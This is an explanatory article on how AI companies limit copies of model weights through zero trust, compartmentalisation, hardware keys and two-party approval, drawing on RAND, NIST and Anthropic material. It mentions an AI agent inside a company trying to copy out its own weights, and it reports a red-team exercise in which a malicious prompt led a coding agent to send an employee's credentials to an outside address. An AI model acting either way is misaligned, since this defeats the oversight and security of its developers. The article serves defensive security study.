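# Zero trust and compartmentalisation as limits on the spread of model weight copies inside AI companies

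## What is a weight copy, and where do copies accumulate?

Zero trust and compartmentalisation are two approaches to computer security that artificial intelligence (AI) companies use to protect their models from theft. Under zero trust, a company's systems check every request for access against a policy, even when the request comes from inside the company's network. Compartmentalisation divides systems, data and staff into closed groups, so that a person or program in one group cannot access another group's systems or data. Both are particularly useful to AI companies because their most valuable asset is a set of files, the weights of their models, and ordinary work on a model produces many copies of those files.

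Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of billions or trillions of weights and an architecture, which is a fairly short description of the calculations to perform with them. The weights are stored on disk as ordinary data, usually split into many files for convenience, and a computer can copy them like any other files.

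In late 2023 Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that almost half of the job went into thinking about "protecting that one file", which held the model's weights and was then around a terabyte. In practice there is always more than one copy. A weight copy is any stored or loaded instance of the weights, such as the finished file, a saved state from the middle of training, a compressed version, or the weights in the memory of a server that is answering users. A compressed version has rounded numbers and a late training state has slightly different ones, but both count as copies because what matters for theft is whether the holder could run something about as capable as the original.

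### What a thief can do with a copy

When a company's weights leak, it still has its own copy and its service keeps running, so it may not notice anything. The thief has the whole product of the training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that the weights combine everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the data and the algorithmic work. Reported training costs at that time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware to run the model on. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

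The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs on the developer's servers, such as filters on questions and answers or monitoring of accounts, and are not copied with the weights. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that a thief can undo that training. How much this matters depends on the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Someone running a stolen copy of such a model could leave those safeguards off.

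A company cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights. It can cancel a stolen password or revoke a stolen key because both depend on a system it still controls, but weights run on any suitable hardware without contacting their owner. They also do not expire, and a second thief can duplicate the first thief's copy for the price of the disk space. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

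A copy loses value as better models appear. Some people in the field concluded early on that guarding weights was futile. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late", since anyone could already download capable models. A Stanford policy brief, which VentureBeat also quoted, found little evidence that openly available weights added much to existing risks. These arguments are reasonable for a model whose equals are free to download, and RAND itself sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model. They are much weaker for a model that is ahead of everything public, which is the one a serious attacker would target.

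### Training and its checkpoints

Companies that keep their weights secret do not usually say how many copies they hold. The best public evidence comes from developers who publish nearly everything, assuming that secretive companies' engineering is similar. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models from first training run to release. The largest has 379 billion parameters, and its final weights take up 758 GB, or two bytes per parameter. To keep sizes simple, we can assume a model with one trillion parameters, whose weights take up 2 TB at two bytes each.

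The first copies of a model's weights are made because hardware breaks during training. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training Llama 3. Without saved states, each failure would throw away the run, so training software saves its full state at intervals as a checkpoint. The K2 team saved one about every 250 training steps. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 450,000 steps for the largest model, which implies roughly 1,800 checkpoints. The system deleted most of them as training went on and usually kept one every 5,000 steps as a milestone, or about 90 in total. A scheduled job also uploaded completed checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial cloud storage service, in case the cluster's own file system was lost.

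A checkpoint is much bigger than the model, because resuming a run exactly takes more than the weights. Training calculations mostly use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. These are too coarse to register very small changes, so the software also keeps a "master" version of every weight at 32 bits, or four bytes. Then there is the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight. The usual choice, Adam, remembers two running averages for every parameter, each at four bytes. Han and colleagues add this up as follows:

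- 16-bit weights: 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 TB for the trillion-parameter model
- 32-bit master weights: 4 bytes, or 4 TB
- two optimiser values: 4 + 4 bytes, or 8 TB
- total: 14 bytes, or 14 TB

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Some checkpoints are smaller. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves out the 16-bit weights, since it can rebuild them from the master version on loading. This reduces the checkpoint to 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for the imaginary model. The paper's checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model came to 1,863 GiB, almost exactly what that figure predicts. Either way, most of the checkpoint is of no use to a thief who only wants to run the model, since the 16-bit model accounts for only 2 TB of a 14 TB checkpoint.

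Whether a checkpoint is a complete copy of the model depends on where it is stored. Thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run models) each hold and save one slice of the model, called a shard. A single shard is not a working model. Han and colleagues' design keeps small, frequent updates in a machine's own memory and in its neighbour's, where they are lost if the power goes off. It also sends full checkpoints to remote storage at longer intervals. All the shards end up in that one system, where they form a complete and durable copy.

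An early checkpoint is a weaker model than the finished one, so some of the 90 milestones would be less useful to a thief. The last few would still be valuable. The K2 team averaged the final four spaced checkpoints of pre-training to build the starting point for the next stage. Checkpoints from before safety training also contain no trained refusals for a thief to remove.

### Reinforcement learning

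After pre-training, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to favour what worked. One group of machines updates the weights, and another, usually called rollout or inference workers, runs the model to produce the attempts. *RPEG* (2026) describes a set-up in which each group has its own copy of the weights. The machines that update the weights hold the full training state, and the workers hold a read-only 16-bit snapshot that the system refreshes from time to time.

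These copies form quickly. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending new weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds, for models of up to a trillion parameters. The copies are also short-lived. In the common arrangement that *When Shards Fly* (2026) examines, each new version overwrites the last, although some faster designs keep an old version or store the incoming one beside it for a while. The weights on a rollout worker may never be written to disk. In *ModelLess* (2026), a new worker copies them directly from the memory of a worker that already has them.

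Rollout machines can be in a different building from the training cluster, or even a different region. According to *NeMo-DCR* (2026), the company Fireworks rebuilds the full model in each region where it runs rollouts, so a single training run can put complete copies in several data centres at once.

Reinforcement learning also leaves files behind. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that, at each checkpoint, saved 923 GB of state for resuming and about 225 GB of plain weights for serving and evaluation. For speed, the larger file went to the training machine's own drive instead of shared storage. The engineers accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if someone replaced the machine. The security concern is that someone could take the drive out of the building with the checkpoint still on it.

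Copies also multiply at this stage. The K2 team used reinforcement learning to train five models, each a specialist in one area such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merged them. All five started from the same checkpoint, and each was a full-size working model. The merge took a few minutes. Merging doesn't remove the original models, so they remain until somebody decides to delete them.

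### Research, compression and serving

Once a model works, more people want to use it. Evaluation teams, which measure what it can do and where it misbehaves, can mostly work through an interface that takes questions and returns answers. Somebody still has to load a copy behind that interface, and the K2 team kept its milestone checkpoints for this purpose. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They read and alter values in the middle of a calculation, so they generally want direct access to a loaded model. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. Interpretability and some kinds of further training are probably the main exceptions.

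Developers also make compressed versions through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware but loses some accuracy. The trillion-parameter model shrinks to 1 TB at eight bits per weight and 0.5 TB at four bits, plus a little overhead. Developers rarely make just one quantised version, and the K2 team published 23 for its six models. The four-bit version is the main concern for theft because it is a complete model at a quarter of the original size. It would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive, though the laptop could not run it at any useful speed.

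Serving, which means running the model for users, makes the most copies by far. A serving node is one server with several GPUs. The nodes in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) have four GPUs with about 298 GB of fast memory each, or nearly 1.2 TB together. The four-bit version fits on one such node and leaves room for the calculations. The eight-bit version barely fits, and the 16-bit version does not. If a company serves the four-bit version from 1,000 nodes that each hold the whole model, it has 1,000 complete copies in memory, or 500 TB in all. Operators may also keep the file on each node's disk to make restarts faster, which doubles the number of copies.

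One copy can span several nodes, so an inventory that counts machines can get the number of copies wrong, sometimes by a lot. At 16 bits, a copy would need at least two of those nodes, so 1,000 nodes would hold at most 500 copies. *TENT* (2026) describes a cluster that ran trillion-parameter models on 32 nodes with 256 GPUs and split each model 16 ways, which implies 16 copies.

The number of copies is a poor measure of theft risk when the copies share the same controls. If 1,000 copies each had a one in 10,000 chance of theft in a year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. But serving nodes are not independent, because they run the same software behind the same controls. A flaw in one is present in all of them, so the thousandth node adds little risk beyond that of the first. A single copy stored elsewhere, under different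 controls or none, can add more risk than the whole fleet.

### The copies that people forget

RAND treats the theft of additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack method. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team either does not know about them or has not protected them. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints left over from training or a copy that a researcher meant to delete. RAND's examples come from outside AI. A thief took a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held records on 17.5 million people. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups outside its main, better-defended systems. In both cases the defences around the primary copy made no difference, which is why RAND wants companies to centralise their weight copies on a few controlled systems.

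Weights do get moved between machines, although they are bigger than personnel records and harder to mislay. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to scale this back. The table below sorts the copies of the trillion-parameter model. The lifetimes are typical, and a company's own rules can change them.

| Copy | Size | Complete? | How long it lasts | Easy to forget? |
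|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checkpoint | 12–14 TB | Yes, as a set of shards | Until the system rotates it out | If the clean-up fails |
| Milestone checkpoint | 12–14 TB | Yes, as a set of shards | Months or years | Yes |
| Checkpoint pieces in memory | A fraction | No | Until overwritten or powered off | No |
| Reinforcement learning worker | 1–2 TB | Yes, usually across several GPUs | Until the next update | No |
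| Specialist models before a merge | 2 TB each | Yes | Until someone deletes them | Yes |
| Evaluation or interpretability copy | 0.5–2 TB | Yes | The length of a project, or longer | Yes |
| Quantised build | 0.5–1 TB | Yes, with some loss of accuracy | As long as the product | Older builds, yes |
| Serving replica | 0.5–2 TB | Yes | Until a new version replaces it | Rarely |
| Backup | Same as the original | Yes | Often years | Yes |
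| File on a researcher's machine | 0.5–2 TB | Usually | Until someone deletes it | Yes, more than any other |

Copies are most numerous on serving nodes and reinforcement learning workers, where a company's systems track and replace most of them automatically. Long-lived copies are fewer, and keeping track of them depends on a person remembering that they exist.

### Who might take one, and RAND's scale

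Criminals might want a frontier model to sell or misuse it. Insiders may abuse their legitimate access for money, out of grievance, or because someone coerces them. States have strategic reasons, and far more patience and money than criminals or insiders. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. In two of the 38, the attacker reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers, without copying the weights. RAND included a method only if there was evidence of real use, or if several experts said that it happens or soon will.

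RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by what a single operation can draw on, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, restate both scales:

| Attacker class | What one operation can draw on | Typical examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart them |
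| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most of their efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: can likely thwart them |
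| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

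Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the higher levels are deliberately worded more cautiously. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its lead author, Nevo, has since written in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

Insiders are a slightly odd fit for the third class. A researcher with a grudge has far less than a crime syndicate's million dollars, but starts out past most of the defences. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. Because insiders are in the third class, a company at SL2 has not planned for them at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for such a company.

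The scale rests on expert judgement, which becomes less reliable for stronger attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basics at the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also thinks it may have underestimated the threat, since most advanced operations never become public. Its feasibility scores are for one attempt by one attacker, but a state can try again, and according to RAND the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year.

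Thiergart would add the AI model itself as a kind of insider that RAND's five classes do not cover. A capable model working as an agent inside a company may have access to the systems that hold its weights, and Thiergart argues that companies should plan for the possibility that it tries to copy the weights out.

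## What is zero trust, and how does it judge a request for the weights?

For a long time companies protected their files mainly through perimeter security, in which firewalls and login systems guard the border between the internet and the internal network. People inside can reach many systems with little further checking. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain that once an attacker has compromised one employee's laptop, nothing hinders lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised system to others. They compare this to an airport where staff screen passengers once and everyone past security can walk around the departure area. In an AI company that relied on its perimeter, an attacker who got inside could reach model checkpoints, serving nodes and backups as well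 as everybody's email.

Zero trust removes the advantage of already being inside a network by checking every request. Designers assume that an attacker is already on the network, and they put checks as close as possible to each resource so that passing one check gives access to very little. The guide's definition centres on "least privilege per-request access decisions". Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. Zero trust also suits model weights because copies are spread over several data centres and cloud providers, with no single border around them all.

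### From the Jericho Forum to current guidance

The idea behind zero trust predates the term. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised "de-perimeterisation", the view that companies should not rely on one fixed defence around a large network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" in work that *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (Campbell, 2026) dates to 2010. After a serious intrusion in 2009, Google rebuilt access to its internal applications along these lines, and from 2014 it published the design under the name BeyondCorp. Its employees could work from any internet connection because access depended on the user and the device. NIST's 2020 guide gave the field a shared vocabulary, and a 2021 presidential order required US federal agencies to adopt the approach.

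More recent guidance mostly covers how to build zero trust systems. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST assembled in a laboratory with 24 technology companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) followed in January 2026 with guidelines for US defence organisations and their suppliers. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts 152 activities into five phases, and the guidelines for the first three phases cover 91 of them. In April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and other US departments published a guide for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another CISA guide, published in June, as a way for agencies to move off older connections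 that depended on a perimeter.

Adoption has lagged behind the guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 of them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that only five had addressed the selected federal guidance by August 2026, and that officials cited limited staffing and funding among their reasons. Some people in the industry already want a successor to zero trust. *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) covers Beyond Zero, a Google-backed trend, and a worry among experts that the AI era needs something more robust.

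An AI company also has to work out for itself how zero trust guidance applies to model weights. Campbell points out that NIST's 2020 guide never mentions model files. Borchert and colleagues limited their project to conventional office computing and did not test a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

### NIST's tenets and components

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they present as ideals that a company may not fully achieve:

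1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection. In an AI company that includes an old backup or a quantised build as well as the main weight store.
2. Systems secure all communication. A request from the company's own network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access lasts for one session and follows least privilege. Permission to use one resource gives no permission to use another.
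4. A dynamic policy determines access. It can take account of the user, the program, the condition of the device, the time, the place and recent behaviour.
5. The company monitors the condition of all its devices and systems, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Systems check identity and permission before they allow access, and keep checking during the session.
7. The company collects information about its devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

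Three components put the tenets into practice. The policy engine compares a request with the company's policy and grants, denies or revokes access. The policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the connection, and issues any temporary credential the session needs. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and blocks traffic or lets it through. The engine and the administrator make up the "policy decision point", and some products combine them in one service.

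The engine gets its facts from other systems. An identity provider stores accounts and confirms who or what is making a request. Device management software reports which machines have current updates, and logs record past behaviour. These control messages travel on a separate channel from the data, so an ordinary machine on the network cannot send commands to the engine.

An enforcement point is useful only if nobody can bypass it. Borchert and colleagues say that any zero trust project should start with an inventory of resources, because a company will probably fail to protect a resource it has overlooked. Forgotten copies seriously limit how well zero trust can protect weights, and people forget many of them. A researcher can open a checkpoint on a local drive without sending a request to any other system, so the policy never applies.

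### One request, step by step

Suppose that a researcher on an evaluation team wants to test whether a milestone checkpoint refuses dangerous requests. The checkpoint is in a central store behind an enforcement point, and the policy for it has six terms:

**allow = identity AND device AND network location AND purpose AND approval AND time limit**

The engine allows the request only if every term is true. Rose and colleagues call this a criteria-based design and leave the criteria to each company, so the six terms here are an illustration, not NIST's list. In the same notation, the crudest perimeter policy would be "allow = network location".

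The researcher signs in on a company laptop and submits an evaluation job, specifying the checkpoint, the project and a running time of four hours. A second authorised person approves it. Submitting the job is itself a request to the scheduler that shares out the cluster's machines, and the policy engine checks the researcher and the laptop before the scheduler accepts the job.

The scheduler then starts the job on an evaluation node. The job now makes the requests, possibly hours after the researcher has gone home, so it needs a workload identity, which is a credential belonging to a program instead of a person. Borchert and colleagues included such service-to-service requests in the scenarios for their later builds. In those scenarios, the company can authenticate both the program and the resource, but the program's access still depends on policy.

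When the job tries to open the checkpoint, the enforcement point holds the connection and forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the engine. The engine looks up each term:

- The identity provider confirms the job's credential and links it to a current member of the evaluation team.
- Device management software reports that the node belongs to the company and has current updates.
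- The request comes from the evaluation cluster's part of the network.
- The project register has an open evaluation that names this checkpoint.
- The approval system holds a valid approval from someone other than the researcher.
- The four hours have not run out.

All six are true, so the engine logs its approval. The administrator issues a session credential that allows the job to read only this checkpoint, then configures the enforcement point to open an encrypted connection. The job loads the weights into the node's GPUs. When the job finishes, or the four hours run out, the administrator closes the connection and the permission lapses. Security engineers call this temporary permission just-in-time access.

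The engine can also withdraw access during a session. In Borchert and colleagues' scenarios, a session ends if the user, the requesting machine or the resource fails a repeat check, or if the user breaks data-handling rules. This is more useful for a database that an employee has open all day than for weights, which a job can read quickly. At an assumed 10 GB per second, reading the full 2 TB of a trillion-parameter model takes 200 seconds, so a repeat check every 15 minutes would usually come after the job had read everything. Closing the connection also leaves the weights already read in the node's memory. Most of the protection for weights therefore has to come from the checks before the session opens.

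### When a term fails

One false term makes the whole expression false, and the connection stays shut. What the company should do next depends on which term failed.

| Term | Example of a failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The job's credential belongs to someone who left last week | The engine refuses, and security staff look into how the job started |
| Device | The node has missed a security update | The engine refuses until someone updates the node, then allows a new request |
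| Network location | A valid credential turns up on the office network | The engine refuses, and staff treat the credential as possibly stolen |
| Purpose | The job asks for a newer checkpoint that the project does not cover | The engine refuses, and the researcher has to change the project first |
| Approval | Nobody has approved, or the researcher is the only approver | The request waits or lapses |
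| Time limit | The job has hung and is still connected in its fifth hour | The administrator closes the connection, and the job needs a new request |

Sometimes the engine cannot check whether a term is true, for example because the device management software is offline. Zero trust policies normally deny by default, so an unknown term should count as false.

Rose and colleagues include network location among the attributes that a zero trust policy can use, but they object to treating it as sufficient grounds for access. When a policy requires every term to be met, location can only rule a request out. A request from the evaluation cluster still has to satisfy the other five terms.

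The main alternative is scoring, where the engine gives points for each factor and allows any request whose total passes a threshold. Rose and colleagues see advantages in this, because a score that takes account of recent behaviour adapts faster than fixed rules. But scoring also lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another. If approval is worth 15 points out of 100 and the threshold is 80, a request with full points on everything except approval scores 85 and is allowed. For something as valuable as the weights, it seems better to keep the six terms as hard requirements and use a behaviour score to raise alarms or as a seventh requirement.

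The six conditions offer less protection than six independent barriers would, because one compromise can satisfy several of them at once. An attacker who controls the researcher's laptop while the researcher is signed in meets the identity and device conditions. If the attacker submits a job, it runs on a healthy company node in the right part of the network, so those conditions are met too. Only the purpose and approval conditions are then likely to stop the request, and they depend on a colleague noticing that something is wrong.

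An insider with a real project may satisfy all six. The engine can confirm that an evaluation exists, but not what the researcher intends to do with the weights. Rose and colleagues concede that a human resources employee can likewise misuse the staff database that the job requires access to. Looking at past behaviour helps somewhat. In their example, the system sends an alert when an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day opens more than 100. A researcher who usually loads two checkpoints a week and asks for 40 in one night should set off a similar alert, but one who takes a single checkpoint during ordinary work would not.

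Adding terms also increases wrongful denials. If each of the six terms wrongly fails for 1% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, the engine will deny 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%, of those requests. NIST's guide warns companies to expect a tuning period in which the engine denies requests that it should approve. During that period, companies will face pressure to drop whichever term causes the most trouble.

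### What zero trust is often confused with

Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, is the most common substitute for zero trust. It strengthens the identity term but none of the other five. A company that asks for two factors in the morning and then lets the employee reach everything until evening still has perimeter security, only with a stronger login check.

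Companies also buy zero trust as a replacement for their virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that joins a remote laptop to the internal network. This is often sensible, because a VPN may expose much of the network to the laptop, while the replacement can limit the laptop to one application. But it only changes how remote staff connect. In the evaluation example, the request for the weights went from one machine in a data centre to another without a VPN. Zero trust also doesn't require a company to remove its firewalls. NSA writes that it "augments traditional perimeter-based security models", and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of the two indefinitely.

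Vendors sell products under the name "zero trust", but no single product provides all of it. Bob Lyons, an engineer at the identity company Okta who contributed to NIST's laboratory project, says in Okta's *New NIST guidelines share a path to Zero Trust Architecture* that "You can't just purchase a solution and be Zero Trust compliant." Okta sells some of the parts, but the laboratory work supports his claim. One of the 19 builds used products from eleven companies, and Borchert and colleagues repeatedly found that products from different vendors needed extra work to function together. A company that buys an engine must also write its own policy on who should be able to load which checkpoint.

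The "trust" in "zero trust" is the trust a system automatically gives a machine or account because of where it is, although the name can sound like an accusation against staff. The same checks apply to everyone, from new recruits to the chief executive, and they protect employees by limiting what a thief with a stolen password can do in their name. Staff still have some reason for unease, because behavioural alarms require the company to record what people do at work. NIST's guide tells companies to assess the privacy risks of that monitoring.

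### Does it only move the trust?

A sceptic could say the name is wrong, because zero trust only moves everyone's trust from the firewall to the policy engine and the identity provider.

Rose and colleagues accept much of this, and call the engine and the policy administrator the key components of the entire enterprise. Anyone with access to the engine's rules could make unauthorised changes or mistakes, and a compromised policy administrator could open connections that the policy forbids. The identity provider is at least as sensitive, because whoever controls it can create an account, add it to the evaluation team and obtain a valid credential. The engine would then apply its policy correctly to false information. These systems are also single points of failure. If the engine or the identity provider goes offline, nobody can start a new session, and an operating error at a cloud host could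 bring the whole company to a halt.

In the first three builds of NIST's laboratory project, the identity products also served as the decision point, so the same software confirmed who was asking and judged the request. Later builds often had several decision points, which avoids relying on just one, but the rules were scattered across products and the decision points did not usually share information. One could have a record that a laptop was out of date while another had a record of its user behaving suspiciously, without either having both facts.

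Perimeter security requires a company to trust every machine and account on its internal network, possibly many thousands of them. Zero trust concentrates that trust in a few systems with a narrow job, which the company can defend much more heavily. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to the engine's configuration, and allowing access to the policy tools only from dedicated administrator accounts. They also suggest running enforcement from several locations, which reduces the risk of an outage without removing it.

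Requiring all six terms to be true also helps, provided that they rely on separate systems. Suppose that each device authenticates with a key in its own hardware, and that approvals go through a system which the identity provider's administrators cannot change. An attacker who takes over the identity provider can then make the identity term true, but not the device or approval terms. If one administrator can enrol devices, open projects and appoint approvers, the six terms protect the weights no better than one would. A fair way to test a company's design is therefore to count the different people and systems an attacker would have to control to make the whole expression true.

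AI agents make that count harder to keep. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that organisations were starting to let AI and other software agents manage security systems. They warned that an agent might face weaker identity checks than a human administrator, and that an attacker might trick one into granting access. Agents are far more capable now, and AI companies use them heavily for their own engineering. An agent that can edit the weight store's policy has as much power over the weights as the store's human administrators, so its changes should need the same second approval.

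## How are people, devices and programs cleared to reach a copy?

A policy engine can only evaluate a request using the information it receives. If an attacker can pass for an employee, or if a stolen credential works from any computer, the engine will approve requests it should refuse. Companies use narrower controls to establish who is asking, which machine and software they are using, and whether a colleague agrees that the request makes sense.

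Anthropic has described its versions of these controls in some detail. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter standard for models that might help someone build weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls on model weights. Six govern who or what may reach the weights, and the other four restrict traffic, storage and movement between systems, or monitor for unusual behaviour.

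Both documents describe how the controls should work, but the exceptions are harder to identify. In 2025 Anthropic was still trying to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six.

### Hardware keys and approved devices

Phishing is often the simplest way to get an employee's access. The attacker builds a fake version of the company's login page, sends the employee a link to it, and receives any password the employee types there. Requiring a six-digit code from the employee's phone as well is only slightly safer, because the attacker can collect it the same way and enter it on the real page while it is still valid.

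A hardware security key, a small device that usually plugs into the laptop, removes the secret that an employee could type in the wrong place. When the employee registers it, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. The private number never leaves the key, and the login system stores the public one. Every later login takes four steps:

1. The login system sends the employee's browser a random number, called a challenge.
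2. The browser adds the address of the page that asked for the login, and passes both to the key.
3. The employee touches the key, which signs the message with its private number.
4. The login system uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks the address.

The address in the signed message is wrong if the employee logs in on a fake page, so the attacker can't use the message on the real one. This works even if the employee never notices the fake, which is its main advantage over training staff to spot suspicious links. But the key only proves that somebody touched it during a login to the real page. It provides no information about the state of the laptop or what happens once the session is open.

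Under device authorisation, Anthropic allows only devices that it manages and has explicitly approved to authenticate to systems containing weights. A common way to do this is to store a unique private number in each laptop, in a security chip that prevents it from being exported. The laptop uses this number to sign a challenge, much as the employee's hardware key does. An attacker who has an employee's password and hardware key therefore still needs one of the company's laptops. Someone who steals a laptop still needs the password and the hardware key, although the employee may have left the key plugged into the laptop.

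Device authorisation also restricts honest employees, which may matter just as much for weight copies. In 2025, Thiergart was concerned that researchers still had weights on their own hardware. If the weight store blocks all home computers, nobody can download a checkpoint directly to one. An employee could still download it to an approved laptop and copy it from there, so the company also has to restrict where people can store weights.

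A laptop may pick up malware after the company approves it. Device health checks look for missing updates, an unencrypted drive or security software that has stopped running, and a laptop that fails them can't connect until someone repairs it. These checks mainly block attackers who rely on known flaws that an update would have fixed. A fully updated laptop with an undiscovered flaw still passes. Much of the information also comes from the laptop itself, so malware with complete control of it may be able to send a false report. Anthropic therefore combines health monitoring with endpoint detection and response, software that records what programs do on a device and raises an alarm when their behaviour looks suspicious.

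### Which software can run

Allowlisting lets only software the company has approved in advance run on an employee's device, whereas antivirus programs traditionally block known malware and let everything else run. Before a program starts, a security tool calculates a fingerprint of its file or checks its maker's digital signature, and blocks the program unless the fingerprint or signature is on the approved list. Malware therefore can't start, whether it arrived in an email attachment, on a USB stick or in a download.

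Anthropic claims only that this control, together with endpoint detection, "blocks execution of less sophisticated malware". The claim is probably modest partly because approved programs have flaws, which an attacker may be able to exploit without starting a new program. Another probable reason is that AI researchers constantly write new programs. A list that blocked every unfamiliar script would stop their work, so a company generally has to approve the interpreter, the program that runs scripts. The list then has little control over what the interpreter runs.

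AI coding agents widen this gap. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine-looking setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

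Hardware keys, device checks and allowlisting could hardly have helped here, because a real employee was running permitted software. The model's safeguards could hardly have helped either, because they depend on what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing message.

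### Stolen sessions

What an attacker can do with a stolen credential depends on how long it lasts and where it works. After an employee logs in, their computer receives a session token, a string of characters that it sends with each request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again. Unless something ties the token to a particular machine or network, anyone who copies it gets the employee's access without needing a password or a hardware key.

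Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour. A token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, compared with six hours for a 12-hour session. This protects weights less than it protects most data, because at the reading speed assumed earlier, a job can read a 2 TB model in 200 seconds, or nine times in half an hour. The hourly limit is therefore more useful against an attacker who needs time to explore than against one who already knows where the weights are. It also does little against someone who controls the employee's laptop and can wait for the next login.

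Network source rules are better at stopping a fast attacker. Cloud services generally accept administrative requests from anywhere on the internet if the credential is valid. With these rules, the service rejects sensitive operations unless the request also comes from an approved network location. Anthropic says the goal is to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own infrastructure. In the February exercise, the attacker would have received a valid credential but been unable to use it on any resource with such a rule. To get further, an attacker has to work through a machine inside the approved network, where monitoring software may detect the intrusion and outgoing traffic is limited.

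Like the policy engine's checks, these measures don't stop someone who is controlling the employee's own laptop remotely. The employee may even touch the hardware key when prompted.

### Two-party approval

To get access to model weights at Anthropic, an employee must authenticate with a hardware key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically after a limited time. An attacker who controls only one account can't complete these steps alone, and neither can an employee acting under threat. Anthropic includes coercion of staff among the attacks it plans for.

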